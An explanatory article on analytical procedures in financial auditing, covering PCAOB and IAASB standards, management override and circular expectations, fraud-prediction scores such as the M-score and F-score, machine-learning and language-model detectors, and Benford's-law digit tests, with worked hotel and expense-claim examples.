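# Analytical review in financial auditing, and frauds whose figures passed the consistency checks

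## How auditors compare reported figures with what they expected

In analytical review, an auditor predicts a figure in a company's accounts from other data and compares the prediction with the reported figure. For example, the auditor can predict payroll from the number of employees, and interest cost from a loan's size and rate. Professional standards call these tests "analytical procedures". They cost much less than checking transactions one at a time. Their main weakness is that the people who prepare the accounts often control the other data too, and can change both.

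### What an audit promises

A company's managers prepare its financial statements, the periodic accounts of what it earned, spent, owns and owes. In an audit, outside accountants examine those statements and give an opinion on whether they follow the accounting rules in all material respects. "Material" means large enough to matter to someone relying on the accounts.

Revenue is what a company earns from selling goods or services during a period. An expense is a cost that belongs to the period, such as wages or rent. An asset is something the company controls that should bring it future benefit, such as cash, a building or money that customers owe. An accrual is an entry that records revenue or an expense in the period it belongs to, even though the cash moves at another time. For example, electricity used in December and paid for in January is a December expense. Margin is the share of revenue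 left after costs, so a shop that keeps $40 of every $100 in sales has a margin of 40 percent.

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the auditing rules for listed companies and inspects the firms that audit them. Under its fraud standard, *AS 2401*, management is responsible for the accounting policies and for the internal controls (the approvals, reconciliations and system checks meant to keep the records accurate). The auditor must obtain "reasonable assurance" that the financial statements contain no material misstatement (a difference between a reported figure and what the accounting rules require). Reasonable assurance is not a guarantee, and the PCAOB accepts that even a properly planned audit may miss a fraud.

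Misstatements come from error or from fraud, and only fraud is intentional. If a clerk enters the same sale twice by mistake, stock, shipping costs and cash receipts don't change, so sales look too high beside all of them. A finance director who knowingly enters a sale that never happened has a reason to adjust those other figures too. Procedures that work against error may therefore fail against fraud, as the PCAOB acknowledges in the same standard.

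### The steps of the procedure

The US rules for using analytical review as audit evidence are in the PCAOB's *AS 2305*. The international counterpart, *ISA 520*, differs from it more in wording than in method. *ISA 520* comes from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), whose standards many countries adopt with few changes.

The auditor first chooses another figure or measure to compare with the figure under test. The relation between the two must be plausible, meaning there is a reason for them to move together, and predictable, meaning they have done so steadily enough to support a forecast. The PCAOB cautions that data sometimes look related when they are not. Its guidance says that relations are easier to predict in a stable business than in a changing one, and that revenue and expenses, which build up over a whole period, tend to be more predictable than balances,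 which are measured on a single day. Costs that managers can postpone at will, such as advertising or maintenance, are poorly suited to these comparisons.

The auditor uses the relation to form an expectation, which is a prediction of the figure made before comparing it with the reported one. The prediction can be based on last year's figure adjusted for known changes, a budget, another account from the same year, typical margins in the industry, or non-financial data such as tonnes produced or square feet of selling space. The source of the data matters most. AS 2305 lists questions for the auditor to weigh: whether the data came from outside the company, whether an inside source was independent of the people responsible for the figure under test, whether the system that produced the data had good controls, and whether anyone has audited the data. Before relying on the result, the auditor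 must either test the controls over the company financial information used to produce it or check in some other way that the information is complete and accurate.

The auditor then sets an investigation threshold, the gap between the expected and reported figures above which they must look further. They base it mainly on materiality, but also allow for several smaller misstatements adding up to a large one. A wider threshold reduces the time spent investigating ordinary fluctuations but lets more misstatements go undetected.

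If the gap between the reported and expected figures exceeds the threshold, the auditor usually starts by asking management why, but management can easily invent a good explanation. Under AS 2305 the auditor should "ordinarily" corroborate management's answer with other evidence. *ISA 520* omits that qualifier and requires the auditor to ask management and obtain evidence relevant to the answer. When nobody can explain the gap, the auditor uses other procedures to determine whether it is a misstatement, and treats the lack of an explanation as a sign of higher risk. Asking a second employee is weak corroboration because staff may be colluding. In AS 2401 the PCAOB describes colluding staff who give the auditor the same misleading explanation for an odd analytical result.

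When the procedure is the main evidence for an important item in the accounts, AS 2305 also requires the auditor to write down the expectation, the factors behind it, the result of the comparison and any follow-up work. This record makes it harder for the auditor to quietly change the expectation after seeing the reported figure.

### Planning, evidence and final review

Auditors make comparisons of this kind at the planning stage to find accounts that look odd and need attention. Statistical fraud scores and tests of digit patterns serve a similar screening purpose. Auditors make the comparisons again near the end, when *ISA 520* requires a last check that the statements as a whole fit what they have learned about the company. Neither use requires much precision. Between these two stages, auditors also rely on comparisons as evidence that a particular figure is right, which is more demanding.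 The standards call this a "substantive analytical procedure", and a PCAOB board member described it as "one of the most frequently used audit procedures" in the PCAOB's *Statement in Support of Proposed AS 2305*.

The other way to get that evidence is a test of details, in which the auditor checks individual transactions or balances against documents, physical counts or third parties. When the PCAOB revised related rules in 2024, it clarified that such a test means performing procedures on each item the auditor has selected, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB Adopts New Rules for Auditors on Technology-Aided Analysis*. One important type is the confirmation, a reply about a balance that the auditor obtains directly from a bank, customer or other outside party.

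Analytical procedures can reveal misstatements that tests of details miss. An auditor who samples recorded sales will never draw a sale that nobody recorded, but may notice that total recorded sales fall well short of a prediction. The PCAOB gives payroll as another example: comparing total salaries with the number of staff may point to unauthorised payments that look normal individually. But where the risk of misstatement is significant, the PCAOB considers it unlikely that analytical procedures alone will provide enough evidence.

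### A worked example

Take an imaginary hotel with 200 rooms, open all year. It was 70 percent full on average, and the average price was $150 a night. The auditor's prediction is

expected revenue = rooms × nights × occupancy × average rate

or 200 × 365 × 0.70 × $150 = $7,665,000. The hotel reports room revenue of $8,200,000. The auditor had set a threshold of $200,000, and the gap is $535,000, so the hotel's manager has some explaining to do.

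The manager replies that the hotel charges more in summer, when it is also fuller. This is plausible, and if it is true, multiplying the yearly average occupancy by the yearly average price understates revenue, because the busiest nights are also the most expensive. The auditor can check the claim against the published price list and the invoices of an outside laundry firm that charges for each occupied room. Suppose these show 90 percent occupancy at $180 in the summer half of the year and 50 percent at $120 in the winter half. The plain averages are still 70 percent and $150. With 36,500 room-nights available in each half, the calculation is now as follows.

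| Period | Occupancy | Average rate | Expected revenue | Reported revenue | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer half | 90% | $180 | $5,913,000 | $5,660,000 | −$253,000 |
| Winter half | 50% | $120 | $2,190,000 | $2,540,000 | +$350,000 |
| Year | | | $8,103,000 | $8,200,000 | +$97,000 |

The manager was right about the seasons. They account for $438,000 of the original gap, and the remaining $97,000 for the year is well below the threshold. But the half-year figures contain two gaps that each exceed the threshold, and an auditor who checked only the annual total would miss them because they offset each other. The hotel may have given a tour operator a large summer discount, and somebody may have invented $350,000 of winter bookings to make up for it.

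The PCAOB regards monthly amounts as generally more effective than annual ones, and comparisons by location or line of business as usually more effective than company-wide ones. Finer data let the auditor account for more of the factors that drive a figure, which narrows the range of differences that could arise without a misstatement. They also make it less likely that an offsetting movement elsewhere will conceal a misstatement. New Zealand's version of the international standard, the XRB's *ISA (NZ) 520*, requires the auditor to evaluate whether the expectation is precise enough to identify a misstatement that could matter, alone or combined with others. Monthly figures fluctuate more than annual ones, however, so the auditor will have more false alarms to investigate.

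### Management override

The auditor's prediction in the example depended on the laundry invoices. Suppose instead that the auditor had taken occupancy from the hotel's own booking system, and that the executive who invented the winter revenue could edit that system. Adding about 2,900 fictitious guest-nights at $120 would raise winter occupancy from 50 to 58 percent. The auditor's prediction for the winter half would then rise to $2,540,400, within $400 of the reported $2,540,000. More frequent data wouldn't help if the executive spread the false nights plausibly across the months.

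Management override is falsification by the people who run the accounting system, who can bypass its controls. In a coordinated fabrication, they falsify several related series together so that the relations an auditor tests still hold. The defence in the hotel's case is outside-held data, meaning records that someone beyond the company's control creates and keeps. To make the laundry invoices match the falsified figures, the executive would need the laundry's help or would have to pay it to wash unused sheets.

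Under the US standard, an auditor designing a substantive analytical procedure should consider whether managers could have made adjustments outside the normal closing of the books. These are typically top-side entries, made at headquarters after the ordinary books are closed. They can create artificial relations between the figures, which lead the auditor who analyses them to the wrong conclusion. "For this reason," the PCAOB writes, "substantive analytical procedures alone are not well suited to detecting fraud." According to an archived version of the standard, the PCAOB's *AU Section 329 Substantive Analytical Procedures*, the paragraph took effect in this form for audits of fiscal years ending on or after 15 November 2004 for larger listed companies, and 15 July 2005 for the rest.

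The rules therefore require other procedures when the concern is fraud. Every fraud risk counts as a significant risk, so the auditor must perform tests of details aimed at it. AS 2401 also requires the auditor to examine journal entries (the individual postings that make up the books) and adjustments that never become formal entries, such as those a parent company makes when it combines its subsidiaries' accounts. The PCAOB lists some signs of a suspicious entry: a seldom-used account, an author who doesn't normally make entries, a posting after the close with little or no description, or a round number. It also suggests surprise visits and stock counts on unexpected dates.

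These measures do not fully close the gap. The PCAOB concedes in the same standard that auditors rarely authenticate documents and are not trained as experts in doing so, and that an outside party colluding with management may return a false confirmation. The reliability of outside data therefore depends on the independence of both the party that holds them and the route by which they reach the auditor.

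### Circular expectations and the attempt to ban them

An expectation can also be worthless without any dishonesty if it is circular, meaning that it is built from the figure under test. For example, hotels commonly calculate their average rate by dividing room revenue by the number of room-nights sold. If the auditor takes that rate from the hotel and multiplies it by the room-nights sold, the result is the reported revenue. The gap is therefore zero whether the revenue is right, mistaken or invented.

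In June 2024 the PCAOB proposed replacing AS 2305 with a standard that would forbid auditors from developing an expectation from the company's own amount or from information based on that amount. The board called this practice "circular auditing". The existing text had not changed significantly since 1989 (PCAOB, 2024). The new standard would also have tightened the rules on choosing relationships and on evaluating gaps between expected and reported figures. It would have capped the threshold for those gaps at tolerable misstatement, roughly the largest misstatement the auditor is prepared to accept in a single account. Under a linked amendment, when an account depends on information the company receives from outside, the auditor's procedures should include examining the relevant information from the external source.

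The Center for Audit Quality (CAQ), which represents the firms that audit US public companies, replied that August. CAQ (2024) supported the intent of the circularity ban but thought it was too loosely worded. "Company's amount" could be read to cover anything the company had prepared, and auditors could hardly work without company information. The CAQ asked the board to limit the term to the amount being tested. It said auditors should still be allowed, for example, to predict interest expense from a debt balance that the lender had confirmed, or payroll from last year's audited cost per employee and this year's headcount.

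The CAQ had a fair point about the wording, but its examples also show how little the ban would have done against fraud. The debt example is strong because the lender holds its own record of the loan. The payroll example is weaker, since a company that invents employees can add them to both the payroll and the headcount report, and the auditor's prediction will then match the reported cost. The proposal wouldn't have treated that expectation as circular, because headcount isn't derived from payroll cost, even though the two records aren't independent. The ban would have caught expectations that match the reported figure by algebra, but not those that match because someone falsified the data behind them.

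The CAQ opposed the cap on the threshold outright. It argued that an auditor may reasonably accept a larger gap when combining the procedure with other tests, or when splitting an account into parts and testing each. The argument about combined tests is reasonable. But splitting an account seems to call for a smaller threshold on each part, at least where errors can run in the same direction, because a $200,000 threshold on each half of the hotel's year could let through nearly $400,000 of inflated revenue.

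The CAQ's objection to the amendment on external information has the most bearing on coordinated fabrication. It wanted the amendment dropped because existing rules already require auditors to evaluate the reliability of company-produced information, the new duty might apply to most significant accounts regardless of risk, and the board had not properly counted the cost. The CAQ may well be right about the cost, but the existing rules let auditors meet the reliability requirement by testing the company's controls over its information, and management can override those controls. The CAQ also suggested that, as data become more detailed, some analytical procedures may become nearly as precise as tests of details, and that the board should then let auditors rely on them even for significant risks. Greater precision would help auditors detect errors, but not data that the company has falsified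 to match.

### Where the rules stood in late 2026

The PCAOB never adopted the proposal. In an agenda update late in 2024, PCAOB (2024) said it would consider adopting the new standard in 2025. It took no action that year, and in December 2025 the official file on the rule, *Docket 056* (2024), still listed nothing after the June 2024 release. The board's leadership then changed, and in May 2026 the new leaders "all but cleared the deck" of pending projects, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Sets Fresh Priorities, Scraps Biden-Era Projects* (2026). Ho (2026), in *PCAOB to Seek Public Input on Standard-Setting Agenda for First Time*, found three items on the interim agenda: changes to a quality control standard, inspections of brokers' auditors, and a long-running research project on data and technology.

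The PCAOB's agenda has since grown again, but it does not include analytical procedures. By November 2026, *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* listed five standard-setting projects, on letters to securities underwriters, auditor independence, fraud, illegal acts by clients, and companies at risk of failing. The fraud project, still at the planning stage, would revise AS 2401 and could address some of the same issues. Until the board acts, AS 2305 remains in force, which warns about override but does not expressly ban circular expectations.

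The international revision is further along. The IAASB unanimously approved a draft of a revised ISA 520 in June 2026, together with drafts on audit evidence and on responding to risk, according to its *Latest On Our Projects* (2026). The AUASB, Australia's standard-setter, summarised the changes in *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026). The draft ISA 520 defines substantive analytical procedures separately for the first time and requires an expectation precise enough to detect a misstatement. It also caps the threshold at performance materiality, the international counterpart of tolerable misstatement, which is the kind of limit that the CAQ resisted in the United States. The auditor would have to investigate any gap above the threshold until it is clear whether a misstatement exists.

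The AUASB does not list a ban on circular expectations among the changes. The companion draft on risk would still require tests of details when an auditor responds to a significant risk with substantive procedures alone. But it would drop the current requirement to perform some substantive procedure on every material item regardless of risk, and would allow tests of controls alone in narrow, lower-risk circumstances. Audits would then depend more on the auditor's initial judgement of where the risks lie, which convincing false figures could influence.

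The IAASB's *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) sets a comment deadline of 15 December 2026, and its *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) schedules the final standards for the fourth quarter of 2027. The new rules would apply to financial periods beginning about 18 months after approval, around mid-2029.

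## Fraud scores, operating data and digit tests, and how well they work

*Audit Detection of Financial Statement Errors* (Hylas and Ashton, 1982) traced how auditors first noticed 281 honest mistakes that had required corrections to the accounts in 152 audits. Analytical review first alerted the auditor to about 27 percent of them. Adding two other sources that take little effort, conversations with the client's staff and expectations carried over from earlier audits, brings the share to nearly half.

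These are shares of the errors that auditors found. They do not give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many errors went undetected. They are also of little use for understanding fraud, because someone who falsifies accounts can pick an account that the auditor rarely compares with anything, or keep each false amount below the investigation threshold. Fraud researchers have therefore started from known cases and looked for what the accounts had in common.

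### The M-score

The best-known result of that work is the M-score, a single number calculated from two years of published accounts. Beneish (1999), in *The Detection of Earnings Manipulation*, estimated it by comparing known manipulators with 2,332 other companies from the same industries and years. The formula is

M = −4.840 + 0.920 DSRI + 0.528 GMI + 0.404 AQI + 0.892 SGI + 0.115 DEPI − 0.172 SGAI + 4.679 TATA − 0.327 LVGI

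Seven of the eight inputs are indices, which compare a ratio in one year with the same ratio in the year before, so a value of 1 means no change. The eighth, TATA, measures accruals in the current year only. Some inputs are meant to detect the effects of manipulation, and others the pressures that might lead managers to manipulate the figures.

The table shows the formula applied to two companies that falsified their accounts: WorldCom, an American telecoms company, and Wirecard, a German payments company. The inputs come from Beneish (2023), in *Perspectives on Fraud Prediction Research*. Each "points" column shows the input multiplied by its weight.

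| Input | What a high value may mean | WorldCom 2001 | Points | Wirecard 2017 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSRI: money owed by customers, relative to sales | Sales that nobody has paid for | 0.865 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| GMI: last year's gross margin over this year's | Worsening business, so a motive | 1.040 | 0.55 | 1.03 | 0.54 |
| AQI: share of assets outside current assets, property and equipment | Costs recorded as assets | 0.886 | 0.36 | 1.03 | 0.42 |
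| SGI: sales growth | Pressure to keep growing | 0.900 | 0.80 | 1.45 | 1.29 |
| DEPI: last year's depreciation rate over this year's | Assets written down more slowly to lift profit | 0.876 | 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.11 |
| SGAI: overheads relative to sales | Falling efficiency, so a motive | 1.158 | −0.20 | 1.13 | −0.19 |
| TATA: accruals relative to total assets | Profit without cash behind it | 0.025 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.94 |
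| LVGI: debt relative to assets | Pressure from lenders | 1.042 | −0.34 | 1.11 | −0.36 |
| Constant | | | −4.84 | | −4.84 |
| M-score | | | −2.65 | | −1.17 |

Beneish treats a score above −1.78 as a flag. Wirecard's score is well above that threshold, and WorldCom's is far below it. Almost all of the difference between them comes from sales growth and accruals. Two of the weights, on overheads and debt, are negative, so a rise in either lowers the score even though in theory it is a warning sign.

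A company with zero accruals and no changes from one year to the next scores −2.48. WorldCom scored lower than that in 2001, while its managers were hiding operating costs among its assets. Its sales were shrinking, and customers owed it less relative to sales. The asset quality index (AQI), the input designed to catch costs recorded as assets, also fell, because the hidden costs went into property and equipment, which AQI counts as sound assets.

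Year-on-year indices can also miss a fraud that grows in step with the business, because most of the indices stay close to 1. Satyam, an Indian outsourcing company, admitted in January 2009 that it had inflated its profits for years. Its scores of −1.354 in 2006 and 0.703 in 2007 were both high enough to be flagged, but the 2007 score depended heavily on one input, an asset quality index (AQI) of about 7. In 2008 the score was −1.835, just below the cutoff. Beneish also lists Carillion, a British construction company that scored −2.113 in 2016, as a miss.

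Beneish set the cutoff low on purpose because he had investors in mind. The M-score converts into a probability of manipulation through the normal curve, and −1.78 corresponds to 3.75 percent, according to the CFA Institute's *Detecting Earnings Manipulation and Fraud* (2013). Under the model, a company just over the line is therefore about 96 percent likely to be innocent. Manipulators' shares lose about 40 percent of their value in the quarter of discovery, while other companies' shares gain about 2 percent. An investor can therefore justify avoiding 20 or 30 honest companies for each manipulator, but an auditor cannot drop clients so freely.

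When Beneish tested the model on companies he had not used to estimate it, it missed half of the manipulators and wrongly flagged 7.2 percent of the other companies. Beneish, Lee and Nichols (2013) found in *Earnings Manipulation and Expected Returns* that companies with high M-scores later earned lower share returns, including within groups of similar size and valuation. Investors can profit from this pattern whether or not the companies broke any rules.

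The number of companies the score flags depends heavily on where it is used and on the cutoff. *Using Beneish model to detect corporate financial statement fraud in Greece* applied it to 25,468 companies for 2011 and 2012, with a looser cutoff of −2.2, and flagged 8,486 of them, or a third. A list that long is probably of little use to an auditor or a tax office.

### The F-score

In *Predicting Material Accounting Misstatements* (2011), Dechow, Ge and colleagues studied a much larger set of cases. They read 2,190 enforcement releases that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, issued between 1982 and 2005, and identified 676 companies that had misstated at least one set of accounts. For the simplest version of their model, they compared 494 misstated company-years with 132,967 others.

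The F-score model has seven inputs: accruals; changes in receivables, inventory, cash sales and return on assets; the share of "soft" assets (anything except cash, property and equipment); and whether the company issued shares or debt. The model uses these to estimate the probability of a misstatement. The F-score is that probability divided by the overall frequency of misstatement in the researchers' data, 0.37 percent, so a score of 1 means average risk. Enron, the American energy trader that collapsed in 2001, had a probability of 1.02 percent on its accounts for 2000, or an F-score of 2.76.

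About half of the misstated company-years had F-scores in the top fifth of the whole sample, so the score does help identify misstatements. However, much of its predictive power comes from identifying the type of company. Moving the soft-asset share from the lower to the upper quartile, with everything else at its average, raises the score by about 0.60, and issuing securities raises it by 0.56. The same change in receivables growth, which is more directly linked to invented sales, raises it by only 0.10. The misstating companies' average score was already about 1.5 in the three years before the misstatement, reached about 1.9 during it and fell to around 1.0 afterwards.

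Dechow and colleagues offer two explanations for the early rise. Managers may have stretched the accounting rules before breaking them, or overinvested in growth that never came and then falsified the accounts to hide the shortfall. In either case, an auditor would see a high score before any misstatement existed.

### Why most flags are false

Fraud is rare among listed companies, at least the fraud that regulators catch, and this does more to limit these scores than any weakness in their inputs. Let *b* be the base rate (the share of companies that commit fraud), *h* the share of frauds that a test flags, and *f* the share of honest companies that it flags by mistake. Then

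share of flags that are correct = *hb* / [*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*)]

Indiana University's Kelley School of Business gives an example with 10,000 listed companies, 60 of them fraudulent. A model correctly flags 42 of the 60 (70 percent) and wrongly flags 3,976 of the 9,940 honest companies (40 percent). About 1 percent of its 4,018 flags are therefore correct.

With the M-score's original error rates, the same 10,000 companies would produce 30 correct flags and 716 false ones, so 4 percent of the flags would be correct. In the Kelley example, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 40 percent to about 0.4 percent, without detecting fewer frauds, for half of the flags to be correct.

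| Test and setting | Frauds flagged | False alarms | False alarms per fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-score above 1.00 | 339 of 494 | 48,282 | 142 |
| F-score above 2.45 | 93 of 494 | 6,665 | 72 |
| Kelley example | 42 of 60 | 3,976 | 95 |
| M-score, 1999 error rates in the Kelley example | 30 of 60 | 716 | 24 |

Raising the F-score cutoff to 2.45 halves the number of false alarms per fraud, but the test then misses four frauds in five. Overall accuracy, which papers on fraud detection often report, does not show this trade-off. In Dechow and colleagues' data, a test that flagged nothing would be right 99.6 percent of the time.

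Some of the apparent false alarms may be undetected frauds. According to a summary by the investment firm Alpha Architect, *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* estimates that two in three corporate frauds go undetected and that about 10 percent of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year. If the Kelley example held 1,000 frauds instead of 60, and the model caught the hidden ones just as well, it would raise 700 correct flags and 3,600 false ones, so one flag in six would be correct. That is much better, but it assumes that hidden frauds look like the ones the SEC caught, and the frauds that escaped may be those that look different.

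Beneish and Vorst (2021), in *The Cost of Fraud Prediction Errors*, estimated the costs of missed frauds and false alarms. They compared seven models, including the M-score, and found that even the best produced more than 100 false alarms per fraud. The M-score therefore did far worse over a long period than would be expected from its 1999 error rates. The newer models caught more frauds only by raising more false alarms, and all seven were too expensive for auditors to use, even among companies where misreporting was more likely.

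By Beneish's 2023 figures, catching a fraud saves an auditor $156 million on average and following up a false alarm costs $1.2 million, so a model pays for itself if it raises fewer than 130 false alarms for each fraud it catches. A model that flags 70 percent of frauds and 40 percent of other cases would catch 217 frauds in the data, saving $34 billion, but raise about 54,400 false alarms, costing $65 billion. This comparison is somewhat harsh on the model, because it counts each fraudulent company once while counting the others once for every year. However, the average saving depends on a few enormous frauds. At the median, a catch saves $6.5 million and a false alarm costs $0.3 million, so the break-even point drops to about 22 false alarms per fraud caught.

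Beneish has an interest in the comparison because he invented the M-score, which comes out best for investors. However, the finding for auditors counts against the M-score as well as other models, and it is consistent with how the big firms behaved. When Beneish consulted for Arthur Andersen and other audit firms, their lawyers resisted using such models because they feared litigation over false alarms. Regulators are in a better position because they can open only a limited number of investigations, which limits their costs.

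The calculation assumes that someone must investigate every flag carefully. An auditor who uses a score only during planning, to decide which accounts to spend an extra hour on, does much less work per flag. The scores make more sense when used this way, as one reason among several to look harder.

### Machine-learning detectors

The older scores combine a few ratios in a fixed formula. Machine-learning models can search more inputs for patterns that nobody specified in advance, which also makes it easier to overestimate how well the models work.

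The most disputed example is *Detecting Accounting Fraud in Publicly Traded U.S. Firms Using a Machine Learning Approach* (2020), published in the *Journal of Accounting Research*. The researchers used an ensemble model, which combines many small decision trees, and gave it 28 raw items from company accounts instead of ratios. They trained it on earlier years, then flagged the 1 percent of companies with the highest scores in each year from 2003 to 2008. Sixteen of the flagged company-years were frauds, or 4.5 percent, compared with 2.6 percent for a model in the style of the F-score.

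Many frauds last several years, and if one falls in both the training and the test years, the model can do well by recognising the company rather than by learning about fraud in general. According to the article, the researchers guarded against this by relabelling the training years of such frauds as honest. But Walker (2021), in *Critique of an Article on Machine Learning*, found that 17 of the 413 fraud cases had two identification numbers each, because a year of data was missing in the middle. The code treated the two halves as separate frauds and left the earlier half labelled as fraud. Ten of the model's 16 successes came from those 17 cases. When Walker restored the original numbers, the model found nine frauds and its precision fell to 2.5 percent, slightly below that of the older model.

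Bao, Ke and colleagues, who wrote the 2020 article, disputed in *A Response to “Critique of an Article on Machine Learning”* that the issue changed their conclusions. They later published a correction. *Should Bao et al. (2020) be retracted?* (Gow, 2022) gives the corrected figures as ten frauds for the new model and eight for the old one. The new model still ranked companies better across the whole range of scores, but it did 13 percent worse on the article's measure of how well it ordered the very top of the list. Its advantage had largely disappeared for an investigator who can only look at the top of the list.

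Gow raises a further problem that the correction didn't solve. The fraud labels come from SEC releases, which appear on average about five years after the fraud, but the study left only two years between training and testing. Delphi, a car-parts maker, misstated its accounts from 2000 to 2004, and the SEC issued its release in 2006. Anyone trying to predict fraud in Delphi's 2003 accounts at the time could not have trained a model with its 2001 accounts labelled as fraudulent. The labels are also incomplete, since Gow could find no such release directed at Enron itself.

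More recent work has not settled how much machine learning adds. In *Predicting material misstatements using machine learning*, Parker, Jiang and colleagues combined raw accounts with data about the audit, and report predicting misstatements one and two years ahead better than existing models. *ERP-RiskBench* (2026), which studies fraud in the transaction records of companies' purchasing and finance systems, finds that published studies frequently prepare their data before splitting it into training and test sets. This leaks information about the test cases into training, for example when a researcher uses all of the data to choose the most predictive variables. *ERP-RiskBench* prepares the data using only the training set, and judges models by the cost of their mistakes instead of by overall accuracy.

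Language models can also read the text around the figures. *Automating Financial Statement Audits with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the models could identify errors in financial statements when they had the underlying transaction data, but were weaker at explaining an error or citing the relevant accounting rule. Fraud is harder to detect when the transactions themselves are invented, because the statements can then agree with them.

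Liu, He and colleagues (2026) tested GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models in *AuditFraudBench*, using SEC cases in which the reported figures may agree with each other while management misdescribes where the profit came from. One task is to classify management's explanation as misleading or not. Another is to sort a description of the misconduct into one of five types, such as recording revenue early or deferring expenses. The models had difficulty combining the figures, the wording and the evidence of fraud.

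To judge an explanation of profits, the models received the corrected figures along with the original ones. This gave them an advantage over an auditor, who would not have the corrected figures until after the fraud had come out. The test also leaves out the base-rate problem, because all the cases come from enforcement files. The researchers used a DeepSeek model to classify the cases and extract information from them, which may have favored the DeepSeek models in the test. Stronger models have come out since June 2026, but a higher score on this benchmark would still be little evidence of how many honest companies a model would accuse.

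### Revenue against operating data

Most of the scores described so far use only figures from the accounting system. An alternative is to compare the accounts with the physical size of the business. A retailer that doubles its sales usually needs more shops, staff or warehouse space, and a manager who invents sales may forget to falsify the records of these as well.

In *Using Nonfinancial Measures to Assess Fraud Risk*, Brazel, Jones and Zimbelman (2009) studied 50 companies that the SEC had pursued for fraud, each paired with a competitor. They compared revenue growth with growth in operating measures that the companies had disclosed, such as floor space, number of outlets, patents and employees. Revenue grew roughly 30 percentage points faster than the operating measures at the fraudulent companies, and roughly 10 points faster at the competitors. This gap still helped to identify fraud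 after the researchers allowed for other known warning signs.

In one of the pairs, an auditor might have noticed that Del Global Technologies, a maker of medical imaging equipment, reported a 25 percent rise in revenue for 1997 while its workforce shrank by 6 percent and its dealer network by 38 percent. At a competitor, Fischer Imaging, revenue fell by 27 percent, staff by 20 percent and dealers by 7 percent, which is consistent with a company in trouble. The mismatch at Del Global was due to fraud, although an acquisition, a switch to direct sales or a price rise could also have explained it.

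Comparing each fraudulent company with a competitor matters because revenue can outgrow staff for honest reasons, especially in an industry that is automating, and the competitor shows how large a gap those reasons would normally produce. The study found that the gap differs between the two groups, but half of the companies in such a paired sample are frauds, whereas fewer than one in a hundred in the market are known to be. An auditor who followed up every large gap might therefore still get too many false alarms, as happens with the ratio scores.

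Dechow and colleagues' results on a far larger sample are less encouraging. They measured employee growth minus asset growth, on the theory that a company with inflated assets would seem to have too few workers. As expected, the measure was lower for misstating companies than for the rest of the market, but it was higher when those companies were misstating than in their own earlier years. A version of the model that included this measure and an indicator for leased assets caught 67.9 percent of misstatements, compared with 68.6 percent for accounting data alone, though the two were tested on slightly different sets of companies.

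These findings are compatible because the two studies compared different things. Brazel and colleagues compared revenue, where many frauds begin, with measures that suited each company's business. Dechow and colleagues needed one measure that was available for thousands of companies. An auditor who knows the client can choose a measure that suits it, such as the number of beds for a hospital or floor space for a shop.

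Auditors may not act on such gaps. Brazel, Jones and Prawitt (2014), in *Auditors' Reactions to Inconsistencies between Financial and Nonfinancial Measures*, gave practising auditors a case in which the client's sales did not fit its operating data. The auditors generally failed to respond to the mismatch when they formed their expectations. Prompting them to consider the operating data helped, but its effect depended on whether they also considered the fraud risk high.

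Auditors may have good reason not to follow up warning signs. In *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism* (Brazel, Jackson and colleagues, 2016), evaluators rated auditors who had spent extra time investigating a warning sign. They gave lower ratings when the auditors had found no misstatement, even though the decision to investigate had been just as sensible. Since most warning signs don't reveal a misstatement, an auditor who always investigates them will usually seem to have wasted time.

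The measures in the 2009 study came from the companies' own annual reports, so a careful fraudster could have adjusted them as well. Many fraudsters evidently didn't, perhaps because few people were comparing those measures with the financial figures.

### Digit tests

Digit tests don't ask whether one figure fits another. They look at how often each digit appears at the front of the numbers in a large set. Under Benford's law, the share of numbers that begin with the digit *d* is

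P(*d*) = log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*)

so about 30.1 percent of numbers start with 1, 17.6 percent with 2, and only 4.6 percent with 9. People who make up numbers might be expected to spread the first digits more evenly.

The pattern arises when quantities grow or vary by percentages. If a company's sales grow by 10 percent a year, they take about 24 years to rise from $1 million to $10 million. They take a little over seven years to double from $1 million to $2 million, and during that time the sales figure always starts with 1. The rise from $9 million to $10 million is only 11 percent and takes about 13 months. Over the whole period, the sales figure starts with 1 for 30.1 percent of the time, as the formula predicts. Sets of numbers that mix many sizes, or that come from multiplying prices by quantities, tend to follow the same pattern.

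Benford's law fails when the numbers cover a narrow range or when somebody assigns them. Adult heights in centimetres nearly all begin with 1, invoice numbers run in sequence, and shop prices cluster just below round amounts. An auditor has to decide whether the law should hold for a set of records before interpreting a departure from it.

Auditors often measure the departure from Benford's law with the mean absolute deviation, or MAD, which is the average gap between the actual and expected shares of the nine digits, ignoring signs. Nigrini (2012), in *Benford's Law*, treats a first-digit MAD above 0.015 as nonconformity and one below 0.006 as close conformity. Here is an imaginary set of 1,000 expense claims.

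| First digit | Expected claims | Actual claims | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 301 | 280 | 21 |
| 2 | 176 | 166 | 10 |
| 3 | 125 | 117 | 8 |
| 4 | 97 | 170 | 73 |
| 5 | 79 | 58 | 21 |
| 6 | 67 | 62 | 5 |
| 7 | 58 | 55 | 3 |
| 8 | 51 | 48 | 3 |
| 9 | 46 | 44 | 2 |

The gaps add up to 146 claims, or 0.146 of the total, and dividing by nine gives a MAD of 0.016. The set fails the test, and half of the gap comes from claims starting with 4. If the company requires a manager's signature for claims of $500 or more, staff may be splitting larger expenses to stay below the limit. Or the company may reimburse a $45 monthly phone bill. The auditor has to check the receipts for these claims to find the cause.

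Small sets of numbers can fail the test by chance, even when the underlying process follows Benford's law perfectly. The average MAD for such a process is about 0.23 divided by the square root of the number of records. This gives 0.007 for 1,000 records, which passes easily, but 0.023 for 100 records, which is well into the failing range. The average falls within the passing range only once there are about 250 records. A fixed threshold is therefore of little use for a single set of annual accounts, which may contain only a hundred or so figures.

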